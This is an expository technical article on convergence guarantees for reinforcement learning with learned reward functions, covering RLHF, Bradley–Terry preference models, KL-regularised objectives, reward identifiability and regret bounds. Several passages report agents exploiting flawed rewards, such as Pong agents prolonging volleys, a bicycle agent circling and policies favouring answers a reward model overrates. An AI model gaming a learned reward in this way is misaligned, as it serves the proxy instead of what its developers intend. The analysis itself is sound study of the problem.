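# Convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning with a learned reward function

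## Learning a policy from an estimated reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number attached to each action, and most of the theory assumes it is given, like the score in a game or a distance computed by a simulator. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function. People can tell a good summary from a bad one, for example, but have no formula for doing so. Engineers therefore estimate the reward from human judgements and train the agent on the estimate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to give answers that people prefer, works this way.

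A convergence guarantee is a theorem that a training procedure approaches a specified target under stated assumptions, often with a bound on how long this takes. When the reward is estimated, a guarantee has to cover learning both the reward and the policy. The estimated reward provides the objective for training the policy, and the policy generates data for estimating the reward.

### States, policies and values

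The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment pays a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, with π(a | s) the probability of choosing a in s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average from a given start:

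V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. If the policy has adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, say), training can improve it by moving θ along the gradient of its value. The policy gradient theorem, as Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, present it, puts that gradient in a form that sampled experience can estimate:

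∇V(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

The expectation weights each state-action pair by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Each update shifts probability towards actions that turned out better than the alternatives.

When the reward is known and there are finitely many states and actions, standard algorithms have strong convergence guarantees. Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values from sampled transitions, converges to the optimal values with probability one if it keeps visiting every state–action pair and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Rawat (2026) gives the proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action converges to a global optimum, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) first proved. The natural policy gradient,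 which rescales the step by the curvature of the policy distribution, comes within ε of the optimum in about 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. Plain softmax gradient ascent can be much slower, and Cen and Chi cite finite problems on which it needs a number of steps doubly exponential in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

### Evidence about the reward

The policy is trained on the learned reward, r̂, which is the current estimate of the true reward, r*. People ultimately judge the policy by r*.

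The simplest evidence about r* is a noisy score: a rater or an instrument reports r*(s, a) plus some random error, and fitting r̂ is ordinary regression. People are poor at this. They drift, and they disagree about what a 7 means. Asking them which of two answers is better tends to give more consistent data, and the common way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a model from 1952 for scoring items by pairwise contests. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, for the same prompt s, depend only on the difference in reward:

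P(a ≻ b | s) = σ( r*(s, a) − r*(s, b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the better answer, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Given n comparisons in which the person preferred aᵢ to bᵢ, the likelihood of a candidate reward r̂ is the product of the probabilities it assigns to those choices:

L(r̂) = ∏ᵢ σ( r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − r̂(sᵢ, bᵢ) )

The maximum likelihood estimate r̂ is the reward function that maximises the likelihood L, usually found by minimising −log L. When the items are stretches of behaviour, the same formula applies with the reward summed over the steps of each stretch.

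Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine the reward's absolute level, because their likelihood depends only on differences in reward. Adding any constant c(s) to the reward of every answer to prompt s leaves the likelihood unchanged.

Demonstrations are a third source. The data record what a competent person did, and the learner looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be a good choice. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are less direct evidence than comparisons, because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task, which rules out tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

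### The KL-regularised objective

Training a policy to maximise r̂ outright is risky when r̂ is only an estimate, so RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting policy, the reference policy π_ref. For language models this is typically the model after supervised training on example answers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two policies assign, and a temperature τ > 0 sets its weight:

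J(π) = E[ r̂(s, a) ] − τ · E[ KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) ) ]

In a one-step problem, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the single action, this objective has an exact solution:

π_τ(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( r̂(s, a)/τ ) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π_τ, the objective for each prompt is τ log Z(s) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_τ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_τ, so π_τ is the unique optimum and any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π_τ.

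Rawat works through a small example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine. At high mileage the rewards are 0.2 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, the reference policy keeps the engine 40% of the time, and τ is 0.5. The weights exp(r/τ) are 1.49 and 0.37, and after multiplying by the reference probabilities and normalising, the optimal policy keeps the engine 73% of the time. Comparisons determine the rewards in each state only up to a constant c(s), but this doesn't affect the policy here, because adding c(s) to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(s). In a problem with many steps, adding a bonus to particular states would change which states are worth reaching, so comparisons within each state are no longer enough.

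The penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy raises or lowers the reference probability of an answer by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its proofs on this property. The bound loosens as the temperature falls, from a factor of 2.7 at τ = 1 to about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

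### Three training schemes

Training procedures differ mainly in how often they change r̂ while the policy is learning, and the theorems differ accordingly.

The simplest scheme fits the reward once. In the standard RLHF pipeline, developers train the reference policy on demonstrations, collect comparisons of its answers, fit r̂ to those comparisons, and then freeze r̂ and optimise the policy. Because r̂ no longer changes, the last stage is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and known-reward theorems apply to it. They establish convergence to a policy that is good under r̂, but they don't establish how good that policy is under r*.

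A second scheme refits the reward between rounds of policy optimisation. The current policy produces new answers, people label them, and the developer refits r̂ on the enlarged data and optimises the policy again. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised version with very short rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws one prompt, one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and obtains a single preference label. It then recomputes the maximum-likelihood reward from all labels so far and sets the policy to the closed-form optimum for that reward. r̂ is fixed within a round, but refitting can change it to any function in the class being fitted.

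The most tightly coupled scheme updates the reward at every policy step. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm of this kind, which updates the reward, the policy and a critic (a running estimate of the policy's value) in each iteration, without waiting for any of them to converge. They treat it as a two-level problem, in which the algorithm chooses the reward by considering the policy that training on it would produce. This is close to how actor–critic training runs in practice, and it is the hardest scheme to analyse because each component's problem changes as the others are updated.

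*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought learned rewards into deep reinforcement learning, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. The policy and the reward estimate r̂ depended on each other. One process trained the policy on the current r̂. Another picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. A third refitted r̂ to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood with an allowance for a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. The three processes ran asynchronously, so the method falls somewhere between refitting in rounds and updating at every step. With 700 comparisons, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks, though training was less stable.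 On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, it matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

The paper offers no convergence theorem, but several of its design choices address the coupling between the learned reward and the policy. It favours policy gradient methods because they cope better with a changing reward, and it adjusts the bonus for random exploration on the robotics tasks for the same reason. On Atari, it trains the reward model for a while before starting to train the policy, to lower the risk that the agent irreversibly learns bad behaviour from an untrained predictor.

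### Why known-reward theorems do not carry over

Convergence proofs usually measure progress against a fixed reference. For Q-learning, the measure is the distance to the optimal Q-values, which shrinks on average with each update; for gradient ascent, it is the policy's value, which rises. If r̂ changes during training, the optimal Q-values and the value of any given policy change too. An update that improves the policy under the current reward can make it worse under a later one, so a series of improvements need not converge. One remedy is timescale separation, in which r̂ is updated much more slowly than the policy, or the reverse, so that the changing reward hardly matters.

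The gradient can also be wrong. The proof of the policy gradient theorem drops the derivative of the reward because r(s, a) does not depend on θ. A reward model fitted to the policy's own output does depend on θ, through the data. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write out the full derivative for a reward model that refits completely to each new policy. It contains the ordinary policy gradient plus a term for the policy's effect on the reward model's parameters, which standard algorithms omit. A related problem affects trust region policy optimisation and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two widely used algorithms that judge a new policy on data from the previous one. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) points out that their derivations hold the reward fixed while the policy changes.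 The paper's own reward does not depend on the policy, and its warning concerns an alternative formulation that adds an entropy term to the reward, which makes the reward change with the policy. The derivations fail at the same step for a reward model refitted to the policy's output, because it also changes with the policy.

The reward data also depend on the policy. Statistical guarantees for a fitted r̂ hold on the distribution that produced the training data, but the policy visits different states as it changes. Christiano and colleagues tested reward models trained only on comparisons from the start of training. These models captured only part of the true reward, and on Pong some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. The labels were synthetic and matched the game's score exactly, so human error cannot explain the failure. The early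 data did not cover the states that the later policy reached.

Collecting fresh data helps with this, but the remaining errors still matter because optimisation raises the probability of answers that r̂ scores highly, including answers it overrates. If r̂ overrates one answer by δ and rates another correctly, training to the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of the first against the second by an extra factor of exp(δ/τ). With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. The average error over the training data can be small even when r̂ overrates a few answers this much, if the data rarely contain them.

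*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) relates a reward model's error to regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses against the best policy. It proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still yield a policy with large regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

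## What must converge, and to what

Papers on learned rewards use "convergence" for at least five different results. Write J(π; r) for the total reward that policy π collects on average when r supplies the rewards. A theorem may then establish any of the following:

- Reward recovery: the learned reward r̂ approaches the true reward r*.
- Optimality for the learned reward: J(π; r̂) approaches the highest value that any policy achieves under r̂.
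- Stationarity: training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the joint objective for reward and policy is zero.
- Low final regret: the policy at the end of training collects almost as much true reward as the best policy π*, so J(π*; r*) − J(π; r*) is small.
- Sublinear cumulative regret: the regrets of all the policies used in training, added up over K rounds, grow more slowly than K.

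Only the two regret results measure the policy by the true reward, so judging whether the trained policy is good requires one of them or an argument that leads to one.

### Which results imply which

Reward recovery and optimality for the learned reward together give low final regret. Suppose r̂ is within ε of r* at every state and action. Then every policy's value under r̂ is within ε/(1−γ) of its value under r*, and a policy within δ of the optimum for r̂ has regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ) + δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2, while the maximum possible value of a policy is 100. However, accuracy at every state and action is hard to achieve with a finite data set.

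Neither an accurate learned reward nor a policy that is optimal for the learned reward guarantees low regret on its own. Take a single prompt with two answers, a and b, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. If r̂ ranks b above a, a policy that always gives b is optimal for the learned reward but has a regret of 1, the worst possible. If r̂ is exactly right but a softmax policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a, the gradient is also about a millionth, and the policy can stay near a regret of 1 for a very long time. Low regret doesn't require recovering the true reward. A learned reward of 10 for a and 0 for b is wrong by 9 on a, but the optimal policy for it still gives a.

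The slow softmax policy also shows that a small gradient is compatible with a large regret. Stationarity can fail more permanently when the reward model is nonlinear. Suppose raters compare a and b under the Bradley–Terry model, preferring a 73% of the time, and the reward model has one weight w, with

r̂(a) − r̂(b) = w³ − 3w − 3

The true difference is 1, which the model class can represent with w ≈ 2.2. But from any w below 1, gradient ascent on the likelihood with small steps converges to w = −1, where the derivative of the right-hand side is zero and the learned difference is −1. The optimal policy for this learned reward prefers b. The learned reward and the policy have both stopped changing, and more data would not help.

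*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations by alternating one step of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. The paper proves that the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the likelihood. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum. That optimum maximizes the fit to the demonstrations, but the theorem does not bound regret under the true reward r*.

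Low final regret also doesn't guarantee low cumulative regret, or vice versa. An algorithm could answer at random for K rounds, collect labels, and then output the answer that raters preferred. Its final policy is very likely to be right, but its cumulative regret is about K/2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of an agent that chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and takes the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its cumulative regret grows only logarithmically, reaching 11 after 1,024 steps, but it never stops making mistakes.

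If the regret of each round shrinks to zero, cumulative regret is sublinear, at least when every round starts afresh, as it does with a new prompt. In one long run, the agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. Leike considers two environments in which the first action leads irrevocably to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, with the actions swapped between them. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot guarantee sublinear regret. If it chooses wrongly, all policies have the same value from then on, so it is trivially optimal even though it gets 1 less reward at every step than an agent that chose correctly. Leike proves that convergence to the optimal value implies sublinear regret when the environment is recoverable, meaning that the lasting loss from earlier mistakes shrinks to zero, and the discounting meets some mild conditions.

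Regret also depends on whether the objective includes the KL penalty. If two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the reference policy picks each answer half the time, the policy that maximises the regularised objective gives the better answer 73% of the time. This policy has zero regret under that objective but a regret of 0.27 when only reward is counted.

### Asymptotic, expected and average results

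An asymptotic theorem describes the limit of an endless run and gives no rate. The probability-one theorem for Q-learning and Leike's regret theorem are both asymptotic. A finite-time theorem bounds the error after K iterations, but it may not cover a run that continues past K. For example, Zeng and colleagues set the reward's step size in proportion to a power of 1/K, so the user has to choose K in advance. If the user decides halfway through to train for twice as long, the theorem no longer covers the run, because the step size was set for the original K.

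A bound on expected regret averages over runs. A procedure that has no regret in 99 runs out of 100 and maximum regret in the other has an expected regret of only 1% of the maximum, but a developer who can run it only once still faces a 1% chance of the worst outcome. Markov's inequality turns a bound on expected regret into a bound on the probability of failure, but the result is weak. To guarantee that regret exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at most 1%, it requires expected regret to be at most 0.001. Direct high-probability bounds are usually much better, because they grow only with log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove a high-probability bound that holds simultaneously for all rounds after a warm-up period, with probability at least 1 − δ.

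An agent whose value converges in expectation can also keep making mistakes forever. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Leike proves that its value approaches the optimum in expectation, but also constructs a set of environments in which, with probability one, it infinitely often makes exploratory detours that lower its value. The detours become rarer, so the expected loss goes to zero, but the value along any single run keeps dipping.

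Finally, a guarantee may apply to the last iterate, meaning the policy or parameters at the end of the run, or only to an average over all iterations. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues bounds the average squared gradient over the run, so some iterate must have a small gradient, but it may not be the last one. Sublinear cumulative regret has the same limitation. Choosing one of the K policies at random gives an expected regret equal to the cumulative regret divided by K. In Leike's example, a random choice among the first 1,024 policies is bad only about 1% of the time, but the last of them is certainly bad. The last iterate and the average can differ even more when reward and policy are trained as adversaries, since the iterates can cycle while their average converges. An average-iterate theorem does not cover the checkpoint developers normally deploy, which is the last one or the one that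 scores best on some test.

### What comparisons can identify

A learning algorithm can recover the reward only as far as the data determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by treating a data source as a function of the reward. Even unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to the set of functions that would have produced the same data. This is enough for a given purpose if every function in the set leads to the same outcome.

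Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so a theorem on reward recovery has to remove that constant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to normalise the reward, for example by setting it to zero for one reference answer to each prompt, or to interpret only differences in reward.

Patchy comparisons can leave more than an additive constant undetermined. If raters compare a with b and c with d, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 5 to the rewards of a and b leaves the likelihood unchanged but can completely change the policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items: Bradley–Terry rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected. This means that if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison,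 the arrows lead from any item to any other. The condition also requires some upsets. If a beats b every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite estimate maximises it. The same answer rarely appears twice in a neural reward model's training data, so the model relies on shared features to connect different answers.

Some noise in the comparisons helps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often raters prefer a to b reveals the size of the reward difference, whereas perfectly consistent raters reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that order is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and x. The order is the same for x = 1.5 and x = 10, but a coin toss between the outcomes worth 0 and x is worse than a certain 1 when x = 1.5 and better when x = 10. Learning the size of the differences from noisy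 comparisons depends on human errors following the assumed logistic curve.

### Potential-based shaping

In problems with several steps, rewards can differ in ways that leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that designers add to a reward to speed up learning. Choose any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential, and add to each transition from s to s′ the bonus

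F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the term for the starting state:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

The value of every policy from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Klassen (2016) adds, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Every policy also keeps the same regret, so a regret bound proved for a shaped version of r* holds for r* as well. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of added bonus preserves the optimal policies under all possible transitions.

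Klassen recalls a 1998 experiment with a bonus that was not potential-based. The researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential-based bonus, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it had gained riding towards it.

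Whether comparisons can reveal shaping depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories cannot reveal a potential that is equal at all starting states, because the shaping bonus then adds the same amount to every trajectory. Short fragments start in the middle of trajectories, where potentials differ, so comparing them can reveal shaping. Unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length, including the empty fragment, determine the reward of every possible transition.

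### What demonstrations can identify

Demonstrations leave shaping undetermined too. The standard analysis assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This amounts to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses all actions equally often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the rewards under which such an expert would follow an observed policy π:

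r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, under which v is the expert's value function. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n free. Without entropy regularisation the ambiguity is much larger, because the data show only which actions are optimal, not by how much.

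The transition probabilities P appear in the formula, so a reward that fits the demonstrations may have the original environment built into it. A small example makes the danger visible. An agent moves between states A and B by pressing one of two buttons. From either state, the left button leads to A and the right button to B, and γ is 0.9. Consider two rewards:

- r* pays 1 for every step that begins in B.
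- r̂ pays 0.9 for every press of the right button.

The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. For example, pressing right in B earns 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 after shaping. Under both rewards, the best policy is always to press right, which is worth 9 from state A. An entropy-regularised expert would also behave identically under both, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

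If the wires are swapped so that left leads to B and right to A, the best policy under r* is always to press left, which is again worth 9 from A. An agent trained on r̂ keeps pressing right, so it stays in A forever and collects no true reward. Its regret rises from zero to the maximum, although neither reward function has changed.

A reward of 0.9 for arriving in B, instead of for pressing right, would still have worked after the swap, because shaping written in terms of the next state works under any transitions. But the demonstrations give no reason to prefer that version. Skalse and colleagues show that letting rewards depend on the next state makes the problem worse. Demonstrations then determine at most an action's expected reward under the original transition probabilities. For every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and for any value we choose, some reward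 consistent with the original data has that expected value in the new environment.

Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* that their algorithm finds a reward for which the expert is nearly optimal, and that with more samples the best policy for that reward comes close to the expert's own. This guarantee is useful in the original environment, because a policy close to a good expert's will usually have low regret. But the pay-per-press reward r̂ fails once the wires are swapped, even though it satisfies the guarantee perfectly.

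Watching the same expert in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different sets of transitions, or in suitable cases two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a single constant. The original and swapped wirings meet this condition. After the swap, an expert who cares about r* mostly presses left, while one who cares about r̂ mostly presses right. If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

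Villin and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound on regret. Their learner first observes the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative about the parts of the reward it has estimated least precisely. After n rounds, the regularised regret of the policy trained on the estimated reward is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, in every available environment. In other environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner observes. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is optimal at a known temperature. A wrong temperature adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

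### Reading a theorem

The table sorts the results above by what they establish. The last column is the quickest way to check a claimed guarantee. If r* does not appear in the conclusion, a further argument must connect the learned reward to the true one.

| Theorem | Target | Mode of convergence | Main assumptions | True reward in the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on a frozen learned reward | Optimality for the learned reward | Asymptotic, with probability one | Finitely many states and actions, all visited forever; suitably shrinking step sizes | No |
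| Zeng and colleagues | Stationarity; policy close to the optimum for the current learned reward | Finite-time, in expectation, averaged over iterations | Smooth reward model; every policy's state distribution settles quickly; exact policy evaluation | No |
| Renard and colleagues | A reward for which the expert is nearly optimal | Finite-time, in expectation, for the returned reward | Linear reward class containing a reward that nearly explains the expert; simulator that can start anywhere; adequate exploration | No |
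| Cao and colleagues | Reward recovery up to a constant | Exact, given perfectly known policies | Entropy-regularised expert; known temperature and transitions; two sufficiently different environments | Yes |
| Villin and colleagues | Low regularised regret in every available environment | Finite-time, high probability, every round after warm-up | Linear reward in known features; optimal expert at a known temperature | Yes |
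| Leike | Sublinear cumulative regret | Asymptotic, in expectation | Value already converging to the optimum; recoverable environment; well-behaved discounting | Yes, and the agent observes it |

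## How reward error becomes policy error

Fitting a reward model usually gives a bound on its average error over the training data, but a guarantee for the policy requires a bound on regret. Deriving the regret bound from the error bound takes a short inequality and an assumption about what the data cover.

### The central inequality

Let π̂ be a policy that is optimal for the learned reward r̂, and π* a policy that is optimal for the true reward r*. Adding and subtracting each policy's value under r̂ splits the regret of π̂ into three parts:

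J(π*; r*) − J(π̂; r*) = [ J(π*; r*) − J(π*; r̂) ] + [ J(π*; r̂) − J(π̂; r̂) ] + [ J(π̂; r̂) − J(π̂; r*) ]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy beats π̂ under r̂. Each of the others compares one policy's value under two rewards, so it depends only on the reward errors at the states and actions which that policy visits. Writing E_π for an average over the visits of π, with later visits discounted, gives the central inequality:

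J(π*; r*) − J(π̂; r*) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · ( E_π*[ r* − r̂ ] + E_π̂[ r̂ − r* ] )

Reward errors therefore cause regret in only two ways: r̂ underrates what the best policy does, or it overrates what the trained policy does.

If r̂ is within ε of r* everywhere, each average is at most ε, which gives the earlier bound of 2ε/(1−γ). The factor of 2 is necessary. In a problem with a single state and two actions whose true rewards are 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, r̂ can assign 0.5 to both. Always taking the worse action is then optimal for r̂ and loses 2ε at every step.

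The sign of the error also matters. If r̂ never overestimates the reward, the only errors that matter are those on what the best policy visits. This is the idea behind pessimism, the deliberate use of low estimates. If r̂ never underestimates the reward, only errors on what the trained policy visits matter. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe this second argument as the standard analysis of algorithms that explore by using deliberately high estimates.

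### From average error to regret

Data rarely pin down the reward everywhere. What a good fit controls is the mean squared error over the distribution μ that produced the data:

MSE = E_μ[ (r̂ − r*)² ]

A policy may visit some states and actions much more often than the data contain them. The coverage coefficient measures the worst such mismatch:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the discounted share of visits in which π takes action a in state s. The average squared error on the policy's visits is at most C(π) times the MSE, and the average absolute error is at most the square root of that. Substituting into the central inequality gives

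regret ≤ 1/(1−γ) · ( √(C(π*) · MSE) + √(C(π̂) · MSE) )

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A makes up almost all the data, and its true and learned rewards are both 0.9. Answer B makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data. Its true mean reward is 0.2, but r̂ gives it 1, which could happen if raters score answers 0 or 1 and B appears only once, with a score of 1. The MSE is only 0.8²/10,000 = 0.000064, but the policy that maximises r̂ always picks B, so its expected true reward is 0.7 lower than if it always picked A.

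That policy has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the bound on its overrating error is √(10,000 × 0.000064) = 0.8, which equals the error on B. The best policy's visits add another 0.008 to the bound, although r̂ is correct on A. The MSE would have to fall to 0.000001 to reduce the 0.8 to 0.1.

A better optimiser cannot remove this dependence on coverage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that choose an answer using r̂ and samples from a reference policy, with the MSE measured on that policy's answers. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio over the comparison policy's answers, which never exceeds the maximum ratio. For any such algorithm and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest possible, they construct a true reward, a reward model and a comparison policy for which regret is at least ¼√(C · MSE). The square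 root in the upper bound is therefore the right order in the worst case.

Limiting the optimisation limits the loss. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It returns any answer at most N times as often as the reference policy does, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. If the reference policy in the example matches the data, then with 100 draws it returns B about 1% of the time and loses 0.007 on average, and with 10,000 draws it returns B 63% of the time and loses 0.44.

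### The same example with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves from the data. Take the data distribution as the reference policy, so that π_ref(B) = 0.0001. The closed-form optimum for r̂ multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((1 − 0.9)/τ):

| Temperature τ | Odds of B multiplied by | Probability of B | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
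| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% | 0.48 |

As the temperature τ falls, the loss stays negligible over a wide range and then rises abruptly. The two answers become equally likely when exp(0.1/τ) reaches 10,000, at τ ≈ 0.011. Lowering τ from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a policy that almost never gives B into one that usually does, although the reward model and its MSE stay the same.

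### Why every candidate optimum stays near the reference policy

The lemma on which Wu and colleagues base their proofs, that an optimal policy stays within a factor of exp(1/τ) of the reference policy, follows from the closed-form optimum. For a reward function f with values between 0 and 1, that optimum satisfies

π_f(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) = exp( f(s, a)/τ ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp( f(s, a)/τ )

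The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/τ). Z(s) is an average of such numbers, so it lies in the same range. The ratio is therefore at least exp(−1/τ) and at most exp(1/τ), which proves the lemma.

The lemma holds for every reward the learner might fit, including a badly wrong one. If the data come from the reference policy, the optimal policy for any such reward has a coverage coefficient of at most exp(1/τ). Without the penalty, the optimal policy typically puts all its probability on one answer, and the coefficient can be as large as the reciprocal of that answer's probability under the reference policy.

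The limit depends only on the spread of the rewards, because subtracting a constant from f leaves π_f unchanged. If the rewards for a prompt span a range R, the limit is exp(R/τ). In the example, r̂ spans only 0.1, so at τ = 0.1 the limit is exp(1) ≈ 2.7, almost exactly the factor by which B's probability rises. A neural reward model with unbounded output has no fixed R, so the lemma gives no usable limit.

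### Why regularised regret is quadratic in the error

Regularised regret is a policy's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective under r*. The central inequality applies to it too, because the penalty does not depend on the reward and cancels. But the penalty also makes a second, sharper bound possible. For one prompt, let

F(r) = τ · log Σ π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/τ )

This is the highest value the objective can reach under reward r. Its derivative with respect to r(a) is π_r(a), the probability that the optimal policy for r assigns to answer a. Its second derivative in the direction r̂ − r* is the variance of r̂ − r* under π_r, divided by τ.

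The trained policy π̂, now the regularised optimum for r̂, achieves F(r̂) under r̂. Under r* it achieves F(r̂) − E_π̂[ r̂ − r* ]. Since the best achievable value under r* is F(r*),

regularised regret = F(r*) − ( F(r̂) − E_π̂[ r̂ − r* ] )

The expression in the large brackets is the tangent to F at r̂, extended to r*. Regularised regret is thus the gap between a curve and its tangent. Taylor's theorem gives this gap in terms of the second derivative:

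regularised regret = 1/(2τ) · Var_mid( r̂ − r* ) ≤ 1/(2τ) · E_mid[ (r̂ − r*)² ]

The subscript "mid" refers to the optimal policy for some reward on the straight line between r* and r̂. A bound of this kind first appeared in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues prove a version with 1/τ in place of 1/(2τ). The variance also doesn't depend on the additive constants that comparisons leave undetermined.

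A small reward error moves the softmax policy a small distance from the optimum. The objective is smooth near its peak, so the value lost grows with the square of that distance. A policy that simply maximises r̂ instead jumps from A to B as soon as r̂ ranks B higher.

Squaring the errors gives a tighter bound only when they are small compared with the temperature, below about 2τ. In the example, the error on B is 0.8, and the quadratic bound uses the trained policy's probability of B as an upper limit on the midpoint policy's. At τ = 0.1, regularised regret is 0.00019, the central inequality gives 0.00022, and the quadratic bound gives 0.0009. At τ = 0.01, regularised regret is 0.54, and the central inequality and quadratic bound give 0.55 and 22, respectively.

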